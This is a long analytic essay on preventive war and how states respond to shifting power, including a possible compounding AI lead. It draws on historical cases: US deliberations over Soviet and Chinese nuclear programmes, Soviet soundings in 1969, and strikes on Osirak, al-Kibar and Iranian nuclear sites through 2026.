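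Two studies have tested the preventive motive statistically, and they disagree. Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) found that the motive was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) addressed the problem that leaders act on expected power, while the usual data record only the power states actually had. They built a statistical model of future power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. When one state's estimated future chance rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war.

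Bell and Johnson's test is closer to the theory and probably deserves more weight, although a statistical forecast is only a stand-in for what leaders believed. There is also reason to expect a weak result like Lemke's even if preventive motives are strong. Debs and Monteiro argued that a government that foresees a preventive attack may give up the build-up that would provoke it. The most dangerous shifts would then never appear in the data.

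The standard indicators of military, economic and demographic strength also do not properly capture sudden jumps in power. Besides Russia's railways and army reforms, Levy lists Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme, all of which arguably gave a rival a preventive motive. A breakthrough in AI would be just as hard to see in those indicators, so the statistical record is a poor guide to how states would react to one.

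### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

In 1992 the political scientist Randall Schweller claimed that democracies do not fight preventive wars, especially against states of comparable strength. In his account, a declining democracy makes terms with a rising democracy and builds alliances against a rising dictatorship. American leaders have sometimes described themselves similarly. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman, who called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and NSC-68, a 1950 US strategy paper according to which many Americans would find the idea repugnant.

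Self-interest also gives elected leaders a reason to wait. They must answer at once for a war they start, but they can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. Democratic leaders are also more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat.

Levy nevertheless thinks Schweller's claim is too strong, and several cases support him. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after the Czech arms sales. Its leaders believed another war was inevitable and had failed to obtain weapons from France or the United States. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003), published a few weeks before the invasion, described it as the first preventive war a democracy would have fought, which is true only if Israel's 1956 attack doesn't count.

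Iraq was far weaker than the states that invaded it, so that war doesn't count against the narrower claim about rivals of similar strength. Egypt in 1956 is a better test, because it was a larger country than Israel and was about to become better armed. Levy concludes that democracies are plausibly more reluctant to fight preventive wars but not incapable of it, which seems about right.

That reluctance might not extend to AI. A leader can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor only if the shift in power takes longer than a term in office, and a compounding AI lead might shift power sooner. Voters also can't object to sabotage that their government keeps secret.

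### When the shift comes from a compounding technology

A state whose rival has a compounding AI lead is close to what Copeland means by deep and inevitable decline. In his historical cases, potential power rested largely on land and population, which change slowly. With a technology that speeds up its own improvement, a state could have the largest army, economy and population and still expect to lose all three advantages within a few years. On Copeland's theory, the danger is greatest when the strongest military power is also behind in the technology. A state that is behind in the technology and weak in other ways would be expected to look for allies if there are several great powers, and would be more likely to gamble if there are only two.

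In Organski's power transition theory, a compounding AI lead could make peace more likely if the dominant state holds it, because the two sides move away from parity and a dissatisfied challenger loses hope of winning. The danger arises when the challenger has the lead. Power transition theorists usually count two states as equal when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power. A challenger whose relative power grows by 3% a year takes about 14 years to cross that range. If its relative power doubled every six months, it would cross in three and a half months. This would make the dangerous period much shorter but also leave much less time for diplomacy.

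The line between a rising and a declining attacker is also blurred, because one state can be both. By 1914 Germany had overtaken Britain in economic output but was declining relative to Russia. The same is true of a state that has grown but is forecast to decline. Michael Beckley, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), argues that rising powers have acted aggressively when they realised that they would not catch their rivals.

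With a compounding technology, both rivals could expect to decline at the same time. Suppose the leader now has 60% of the two states' combined power. It thinks its rival will copy its models and overtake it with a larger industrial base, while the laggard thinks the lead will compound.

| | Now | Leader's forecast | Laggard's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of power | 60% | 40% | 90% |
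| Laggard's share of power | 40% | 60% | 10% |

The leader expects to lose 20 percentage points and the laggard expects to lose 30. They can't both be right, but each will act on its own forecast. Neither would offer the early concessions that can prevent a war in the bargaining model, because each believes the other is rising. The leader would also be tempted to use its advantage before it disappeared, like Copeland's dominant power. The laggard would be in something like Japan's position in 1941.

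If the two governments agreed on a forecast, the contradiction would disappear, but the danger might remain. In the earlier example of a leader that accelerates to 16 times its starting capability and then stalls, the follower is the declining state until month 11.25. From then on, the leader is the declining state, because the follower draws level six months later. Each government would therefore still have a period in which it expected to lose ground.

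Both states might also agree that the outcome was uncertain, with some chance that either would end up dominating the other. Each could then fear decline without expecting it on average. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) contains a formal model in which the most dangerous shifts in power are the less probable but more extreme ones. The paper's data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support a different result from the same model, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. If the result about extreme shifts also holds outside the model, a government that thought a compounding lead unlikely could still have a strong motive for preventive war.

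Dominant states have often failed to act on such fears in time. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* that they find it hard to identify a future challenger, partly because a rising state may accommodate them early on to avoid hostility. If a technological lead compounded, a laggard might also find it hard to identify the threat while the lead was small, when an attack would have the best chance of stopping it.

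## Why did the superpowers leave the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes alone?

Between 1945 and 1969, American and Soviet officials considered attacking a rival over its nuclear weapons at least three times, but never did. The Americans debated war with the Soviet Union until 1954, and strikes on Chinese nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. In 1969 Soviet officials asked foreigners how their governments would react to a strike on China. Each time, the state considering an attack had far more nuclear weapons than its target and expected that advantage to shrink.

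### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its officials knew that the monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only its firmest allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

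A preventive war against the Soviet Union would have been hard to win. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

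The debate continued after the test because the Soviet Union did not yet have an arsenal. NSC-68, the US strategy paper of April 1950, expected it to have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do serious damage to the United States in a surprise attack. The paper considered starting a war before then and advised against it. It expected many Americans to find such a war morally repugnant, and it doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet government surrender. It argued that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, so a long war would ruin the allies that the United States wanted to protect. Even after a victory, it expected so many people abroad to regard the war as unjust that a stable international order would be hard to build.

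President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September. The air force had just suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) argues that the idea had more influence inside the government than these public rejections suggest. Many officials saw American nuclear superiority as an asset that lost value every year, and their willingness to take risks rose and fell with the military balance. In the winter of 1950–51, when they thought the country unready for a general war, they avoided widening the war in Korea. By 1953, after a large build-up, they were much more willing to escalate. If Trachtenberg is right, the preventive motive made American policy more aggressive without causing a war, much as Copeland's theory predicts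 for a state that still had other ways to resist decline.

In 1953 Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterrence might create a duty to go to war, but in 1954 he came to firmly oppose the idea. That spring a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering a deliberate war before Soviet hydrogen bombs made one too dangerous. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. In June Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. The national security policy he approved in January 1955 rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

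Eisenhower's reasons for not attacking were partly moral, but by then the Soviet Union could also hit back. Earlier, when the United States could have attacked with little risk to its own cities, it had too few bombs to be confident of winning.

### Kennedy sounds out Khrushchev

President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb more seriously than his advisers later admitted. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used newly declassified papers to show that his administration did much more than discuss the problem. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay the Chinese programme. He and many of his officials thought Mao's government was more reckless about nuclear war than Khrushchev's.

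In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a test ban, from diplomatic pressure and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon, but their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. China might sign under pressure and then cheat, and the United States would risk retaliation and a wider war if it acted alone. LeMay thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in on the issue.

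American officials therefore kept considering joint action with Moscow. A Pentagon paper written that June proposed joint steps escalating from persuasion to air strikes. At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that with Soviet help "an accidental drop on their facilities" could deal with the Chinese. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, points out that such an accident would have been difficult to stage so deep inside China.

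Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow in July to conclude the test ban. On 15 July he instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. The instruction did not specify the action, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest. He also refused to isolate China while France, too, stayed outside the test ban. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties had just broken down, and Khrushchev would have lost a great deal of support in the communist world if he had plotted with the United States against another communist state.

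Planning went on without the Soviet Union. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. By mid-December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

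### What a strike would have gained

The most thorough analysis came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council. In 1963 he had studied what China would do with nuclear weapons. He concluded that they would not change the real balance of power, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He thought Chinese leaders wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on China, and he expected them to remain cautious. He was more concerned about the political effects, because neighbouring countries might seek an accommodation with China, and India or Japan might want bombs of their own.

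In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, Johnson (1964) then asked what the United States could do about the programme. He finished the study on 14 April, after discussing a draft with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. He estimated that a successful attack would put the Chinese facilities out of operation for four to five years at best.

The United States knew of two important production sites, a supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou and a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou that it believed was unfinished. Its photographs covered nearly the whole country, but small reactors were hard to recognise in them. To delay the programme by more than a few years, the attackers would also have had to destroy research laboratories, which look like ordinary buildings from the air, and probably kill the scientists and engineers. Otherwise, China would have rebuilt its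 plants, probably underground and behind stronger air defences, as Johnson argued in a later memo, and a later president would have faced the same decision under worse conditions.

Timing was also a problem. An early attack would be easier militarily, because once China had a stockpile the United States would have to hit airfields and missile sites as well. But an attack would be hardest to justify before China had tested a bomb or threatened anyone with it. Robert Johnson looked for a legal basis for an attack in arms control treaties that might deny new states the right to nuclear weapons. He did not expect France to sign them, or the Soviet Union to sign without France. Even if both signed, the treaties would not have authorised one country to bomb another. Unless a strike responded to major Chinese aggression, he expected much of the world to see it as an attempt by a white nation to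 keep non-white countries weak.

Sabotage looked more politically feasible. A team of 100 men from Taiwan might overpower the guards at one site and damage key equipment before Chinese forces killed them, but they could not destroy a whole plant. After one raid China would protect the other sites, so teams would have to attack every site at about the same time. China might make superficial repairs, leaving the Americans unable to tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked. It might also retaliate against Taiwan, and the United States would have to choose between accepting the damage and widening the conflict.

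Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, was not convinced and complained that a related State Department paper played down the issue too much. Historians do not know whether the president read the full study, but Burr and Richelson found that he was sent a short summary at the end of April. The summary advised against military action, except possibly as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

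### The wrong forecast and the September decision

American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as the first bombs of all the other nuclear powers had. They therefore paid most attention to Baotou, but the site had no plutonium reactor. It made uranium tetrafluoride, an ingredient for enrichment. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule, had produced its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964.

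Their forecasts of the first test changed as follows.

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 at the earliest, probably later, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at the earliest, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Possible at any time, expected within six to eight months |
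| **Actual test** | **16 October 1964** |

The air force's planners erred in the other direction, warning in a February 1961 memo that China might test a bomb late that year, almost three years before it did (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*).

The August 1964 forecast of China's first nuclear test is the most instructive mistake. Satellite photographs had just shown a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, and the analysts recognised that the test site could be ready in two months. They still predicted a later test because they thought China lacked the material for a bomb. Chinese workers had assembled the first test device, including its nuclear core, a week before the forecast. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, had less technical knowledge but correctly expected an earlier test. He doubted that China would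 build such a tower unless it was planning a test, according to Burr in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. He also believed an intelligence report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's president to expect a test in October.

On 15 September the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and Bundy met at the State Department. They preferred to let China's test happen rather than take unprovoked military action alone. If China and the United States were at war, they would consider attacking the nuclear sites. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union about a joint warning or even joint preventive action. President Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower.

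The president had other reasons to avoid a confrontation. He was running for re-election as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, and he did not want the Vietnam conflict to become a war with China. It is unclear how much Robert Johnson's analysis mattered beside these concerns. The approach to Dobrynin suggests the decision was less final than it looks now. If the Soviet government had agreed to cooperate, it would have removed the objection LeMay had thought most important, and the advisers might well have reconsidered a strike.

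Such a strike would probably have come too late to prevent the first test. The commando plans centred on Baotou, and a successful raid there would have left the uranium plant at Lanzhou running. Bombing both sites could have delayed later weapons, but the core of the first bomb was already at the Jiuquan complex in the north-west.

### After the Chinese test

The State Department had announced on 29 September that a test might be near, which lessened the shock. On 16 October President Johnson played down the explosion and promised to defend America's Asian allies. Three days later his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told congressional leaders that the United States had 2,700 nuclear weapons ready for use that would survive an attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, he said 800 of them would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union.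 With that margin, the administration could wait and see what China did.

Chiang Kai-shek could not be so relaxed. He told an American visitor that Taiwan was the target and that retaliation after its destruction would be no comfort. He wanted the means to destroy China's nuclear sites, but the United States did not provide them. A declining state's allies may therefore have a stronger motive for a preventive attack than the state itself.

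Some American officials still thought a strike worthwhile. In December George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated both the harm China could do by destroying two or three large American cities and the value of a strike as a warning to other would-be nuclear powers. A presidential committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, considered a strike but left it out of its January 1965 report and recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons instead.

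### The Soviet soundings of 1969

The Soviet Union helped build the Chinese bomb programme that it later considered attacking. Shen and Xia found in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the last Soviet nuclear advisers left China by August 1960, which set the programme back but came far too late to stop it. By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb and a missile with a nuclear warhead. It probably had a few dozen weapons, few if any of which could reach Moscow.

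In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao Island, in a border river, and clashes continued into the summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov suggested that this would end the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao so badly that his opponents could take over. Stearman answered that the United States would view an attack with great concern. Soviet officials also sounded out European communist parties. Early in September Elliot Richardson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, said in a speech that the United States could not be indifferent if the quarrel became a major war.

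Six years after Harriman's visit, the Soviet Union put the question to the United States, which also declined to help. President Nixon was already looking for better relations with China, partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. In an October 1963 paper, the State Department analyst Helmut Sonnenfeldt had argued that a modest Chinese force able to threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might serve American interests.

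The reasons for Soviet restraint are less well documented than the American ones. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack on China. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly replied that a few bombs would not defeat so large a country and that the Soviet Union could be drawn into an endless war. Shevchenko also wrote that Dobrynin warned of a strong American reaction. Shevchenko's account is secondhand, but the arguments in it closely resemble those in the American papers. It contains hardly any legal or moral objections.

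The soundings may also have been a bluff. Soviet leaders wanted China to negotiate about the border, and a government planning a surprise attack would have had good reason to keep quiet. But it would also have wanted to know beforehand whether the United States would stay out. Either way, the threat seems to have worked. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began on 20 October, after Chinese leaders had dispersed from the capital for fear of an attack.

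### Did the feared shift come about?

The Soviet Union built the arsenal that NSC-68 predicted, and the United States permanently lost its safety from nuclear attack, but the Soviet Union did not conquer Western Europe. Waiting was still very dangerous, because the crises over Berlin and Cuba could have ended in nuclear war, and the peaceful outcome was partly luck.

For several decades, American fears about China proved greatly exaggerated. In October 1964 the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs predicted that by 1980 the United States would have to reckon with 100 million American deaths in any serious conflict with China. In 1980 China was only beginning to test long-range missiles at full range. China did not use its bomb as cover for a war of conquest, and Burr and Richelson judge that the CIA and State Department analysts who had expected caution were far closer to the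 truth than Kennedy and Bundy. The 1969 ambush shows that China's caution had limits, but Robert Johnson had thought a nuclear-armed China might try that kind of local military pressure.

The bomb spread through Asia more slowly than officials had feared. India tested a device in 1974, and Japan never built one. According to Burr, no American official seems to have foreseen that China would later apparently supply nuclear weapons technology to others. China did build the large arsenal that the Pentagon had worried about, but half a century after the debate. A strike in 1964 that delayed the programme by four or five years would hardly have prevented that buildup, and it might have made an enemy of the country that Nixon visited in 1972.

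### A deterrent or dominance

Robert Johnson argued that a strike would achieve little and, separately, that the Chinese bomb would change little. If he had expected the bomb to let China dominate the United States within a few years, his second argument would have failed, and a delay of four or five years might have looked worthwhile. His first argument would still have held, because undiscovered sites, surviving scientists and the danger to Taiwan would have been the same whatever the weapon could do. Bundy and Rathjens had much the same intelligence as Johnson, but they rated the threat higher and were more inclined to attack.

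No one in 1964 or 1969 expected a Chinese bomb to bring dominance over a superpower, so the decisions about China are weak evidence of how states would treat a rival expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They are better evidence that governments notice the practical obstacles to a strike even when their leaders badly want one to work. All three cases were chosen because no attack took place, so they provide no evidence of how often states show restraint.

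The American debate about the Soviet Union is a closer parallel, because NSC-68 said that Soviet leaders wanted to dominate the world. But it recommended a rapid build-up as an alternative to war, and after the Korean War began, American military spending more than tripled in about three years. The United States had the larger economy and could expect to keep up. A state facing a compounding AI lead might spend just as heavily and still fall further behind each year.

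## What did attacks on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear sites achieve?

In 1964 Robert Johnson expected that bombing China's nuclear sites would gain the United States four to five years at best. Nobody tested that forecast, but Israel has since attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the United States joined it against Iran in 2025 and 2026. The attackers destroyed most of the buildings and machines they aimed at, but it is much less clear how much time they gained.

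| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | An unfinished reactor | Disputed, possibly none | No retaliation, but a secret weapons programme |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild | Denied having a reactor |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Replaced the centrifuges, built up cyber forces |
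| Iran, June 2025 | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges | A few months to two years | Missile attacks, no inspections of bombed sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Mostly buildings at sites already hit | Little or none beyond 2025 | Regional war, disruption of the Strait of Hormuz |

### Osirak

In the late 1970s France began building Iraq a research reactor called Osirak near Baghdad. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a state can extract and use in bombs. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would do this and that an Iraqi bomb could destroy Israel. Begin wanted to act before the reactor held any fuel, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also faced an election at the end of June 1981 and doubted his opponents would order a strike if they won.

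On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqis and a French technician. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged the site the previous September. Iraq was still at war with Iran and did not retaliate against Israel. France never rebuilt the reactor.

For a long time many people regarded the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as proof that preventive attacks work. The political science blog Duck of Minerva contrasts a typical version of this story, in which the raid ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever, with the work of political scientist Dan Reiter. Reiter argued that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had misused it. He also thought the raid might have made Saddam more determined to get the bomb.

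Evidence available since the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports much of this. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of the article in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Afterwards Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than using a reactor but easier to hide. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, later said that the programme grew from 400 specialists to 7,000 and from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of Hamza's testimony, so these figures are uncertain. Braut-Hegghammer also found that, despite great waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a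 nuclear weapons capability ten years after the raid.

Defenders of the raid have two good replies. The first is that Saddam wanted a bomb anyway. In the same issue of the journal *International Security*, Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to argue that he had hoped since the late 1970s that nuclear weapons would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel. Iraq might therefore have started a secret programme even without the raid, and it would still have had Osirak.

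The second reply is that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. If it had kept Osirak and built one by then, the United States might not have dared to drive Iraq out. Even if this is right, the raid only delayed the programme, which was stopped after Iraq lost the 1991 war and UN inspectors found and dismantled its nuclear plants. The coalition's bombing planners had not known about many of these plants.

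Braut-Hegghammer is more convincing about what Iraq did after the raid than about what it would have done otherwise. The raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors and French technicians could watch, and Iraq replaced it with a programme that outsiders largely failed to detect. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns more generally that a strike may halt a programme temporarily but push it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

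### Al-Kibar

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. The reactor resembled the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, which had produced plutonium for bombs, and no inspectors had ever visited it. It was a more plausible source of weapons material than Osirak. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies, though confident that the building was a reactor, had found no plant for extracting the plutonium.

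Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. Syria said the building had nothing to do with nuclear work, cleared the wreckage and built another in its place. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

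The attack on al-Kibar was the most successful of these, because Syria has made no known attempt to replace the reactor. Syria had depended on North Korea for the design and had put most of its effort into one site. The raid was not the only cause, since the civil war that began in 2011 left the government without the money or security to start again.

### Stuxnet

Iran was a harder target because it made its own centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and could replace those it lost. Stuxnet, a malicious computer program, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Former officials and independent experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. The United States hoped to slow Iran down and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant.

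The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. It installed new ones within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials privately claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the attack had almost no effect on when Iran could build a bomb.

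Iran built up its own cyber forces instead of responding with military force, and American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and several American banks in 2012. Sabotage carried much less risk of war than bombing, but Iran could repair the damage and learn from it.

A 2015 agreement gained more time. Iran accepted inspections, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the next year, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer.

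### The strikes of June 2025

American and Israeli intelligence agencies saw much the same signs that Iran was doing research relevant to weapons, but interpreted them differently. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts wanted conclusive evidence that Iran was building a weapon, while the Israelis put more weight on early warning. Their different views of urgency and military doctrine also contributed to the disagreement. Debs and Monteiro described a similar problem, in which a government has to decide whether to strike without proof.

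Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Over 12 days it bombed enrichment plants and laboratories and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The targets listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* include Sanjarian, a site from Iran's old weapons programme that had recently shown signs of activity. On 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant too deep under a mountain for Israel's bombs to reach.

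The June 2025 strikes on Iran did far more damage than Stuxnet. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports a think tank's conclusion that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action and that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants. But the strikes probably did not destroy the uranium Iran had already enriched.

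Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the setback at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. These estimates are hard to compare because a state that has lost its known plants may still be able to make one crude bomb from hidden uranium much sooner than it could rebuild a whole enrichment industry.

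Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. It also fired at an American base in Qatar, but gave enough warning to avoid deaths. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran was unusually weak at the time. In 2024 Israel had destroyed some of Iran's best air defences and badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack.

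### The war of 2026

The strikes of June 2025 did not settle the nuclear dispute with Iran. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, agreed to new inspection rules in September and cancelled that agreement in November. *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (Bloomberg Government, 27 February 2026) reported that satellite images showed work at the bombed enrichment sites, and that inspectors could not determine the purpose of the work. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

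This war had much wider aims. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, reports that they ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Prevention was therefore one of several motives, as Levy found in other wars.

The attackers did comparatively little new damage to nuclear sites. In satellite images, the IAEA saw damaged entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and a wrecked structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* reports that American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets. After two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate from the previous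 summer of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Israel National News reports that estimate as nine months to a year.

The escalation was far worse than in 2025. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, including data centres in the Gulf. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. By November the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion, according to the Pentagon. A memorandum in June offered Iran sanctions relief and required it at least to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026), but the ceasefire collapsed in July. According to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026), the United States shifted towards economic pressure in August. In early December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less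 intensely than at the start of the war, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### What remains of Iran's programme

The most important unknown is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, puts the stock at 440.9 kg on the day Israel first attacked. The agency usually counts about 42 kg as enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for ten. The agency also reports that it can no longer tell how large the stock is or where Iran keeps it.

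More specific estimates of where Iran's enriched uranium is stored disagree. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites a February IAEA estimate that about 440 kg was at Isfahan. It also cites the Institute for Science and International Security, which thinks only 265 to 287 kg may remain there, with up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Most of the material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Iran would need to remove and hide only a tenth of the total to have enough for a bomb.

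Iran would also need working centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in tunnels that the attackers bombed. Another possible site is a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes as a candidate for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike the complex, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

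Current forecasts conflict mostly because it is uncertain whether Iran has a hidden, working enrichment plant. With one, Iran could enrich enough uranium for several bombs within weeks. The American estimate of nine months to a year covers building a weapon, which also requires turning the uranium into metal and assembling a device. If Iran has no working plant, even that estimate may be too short.

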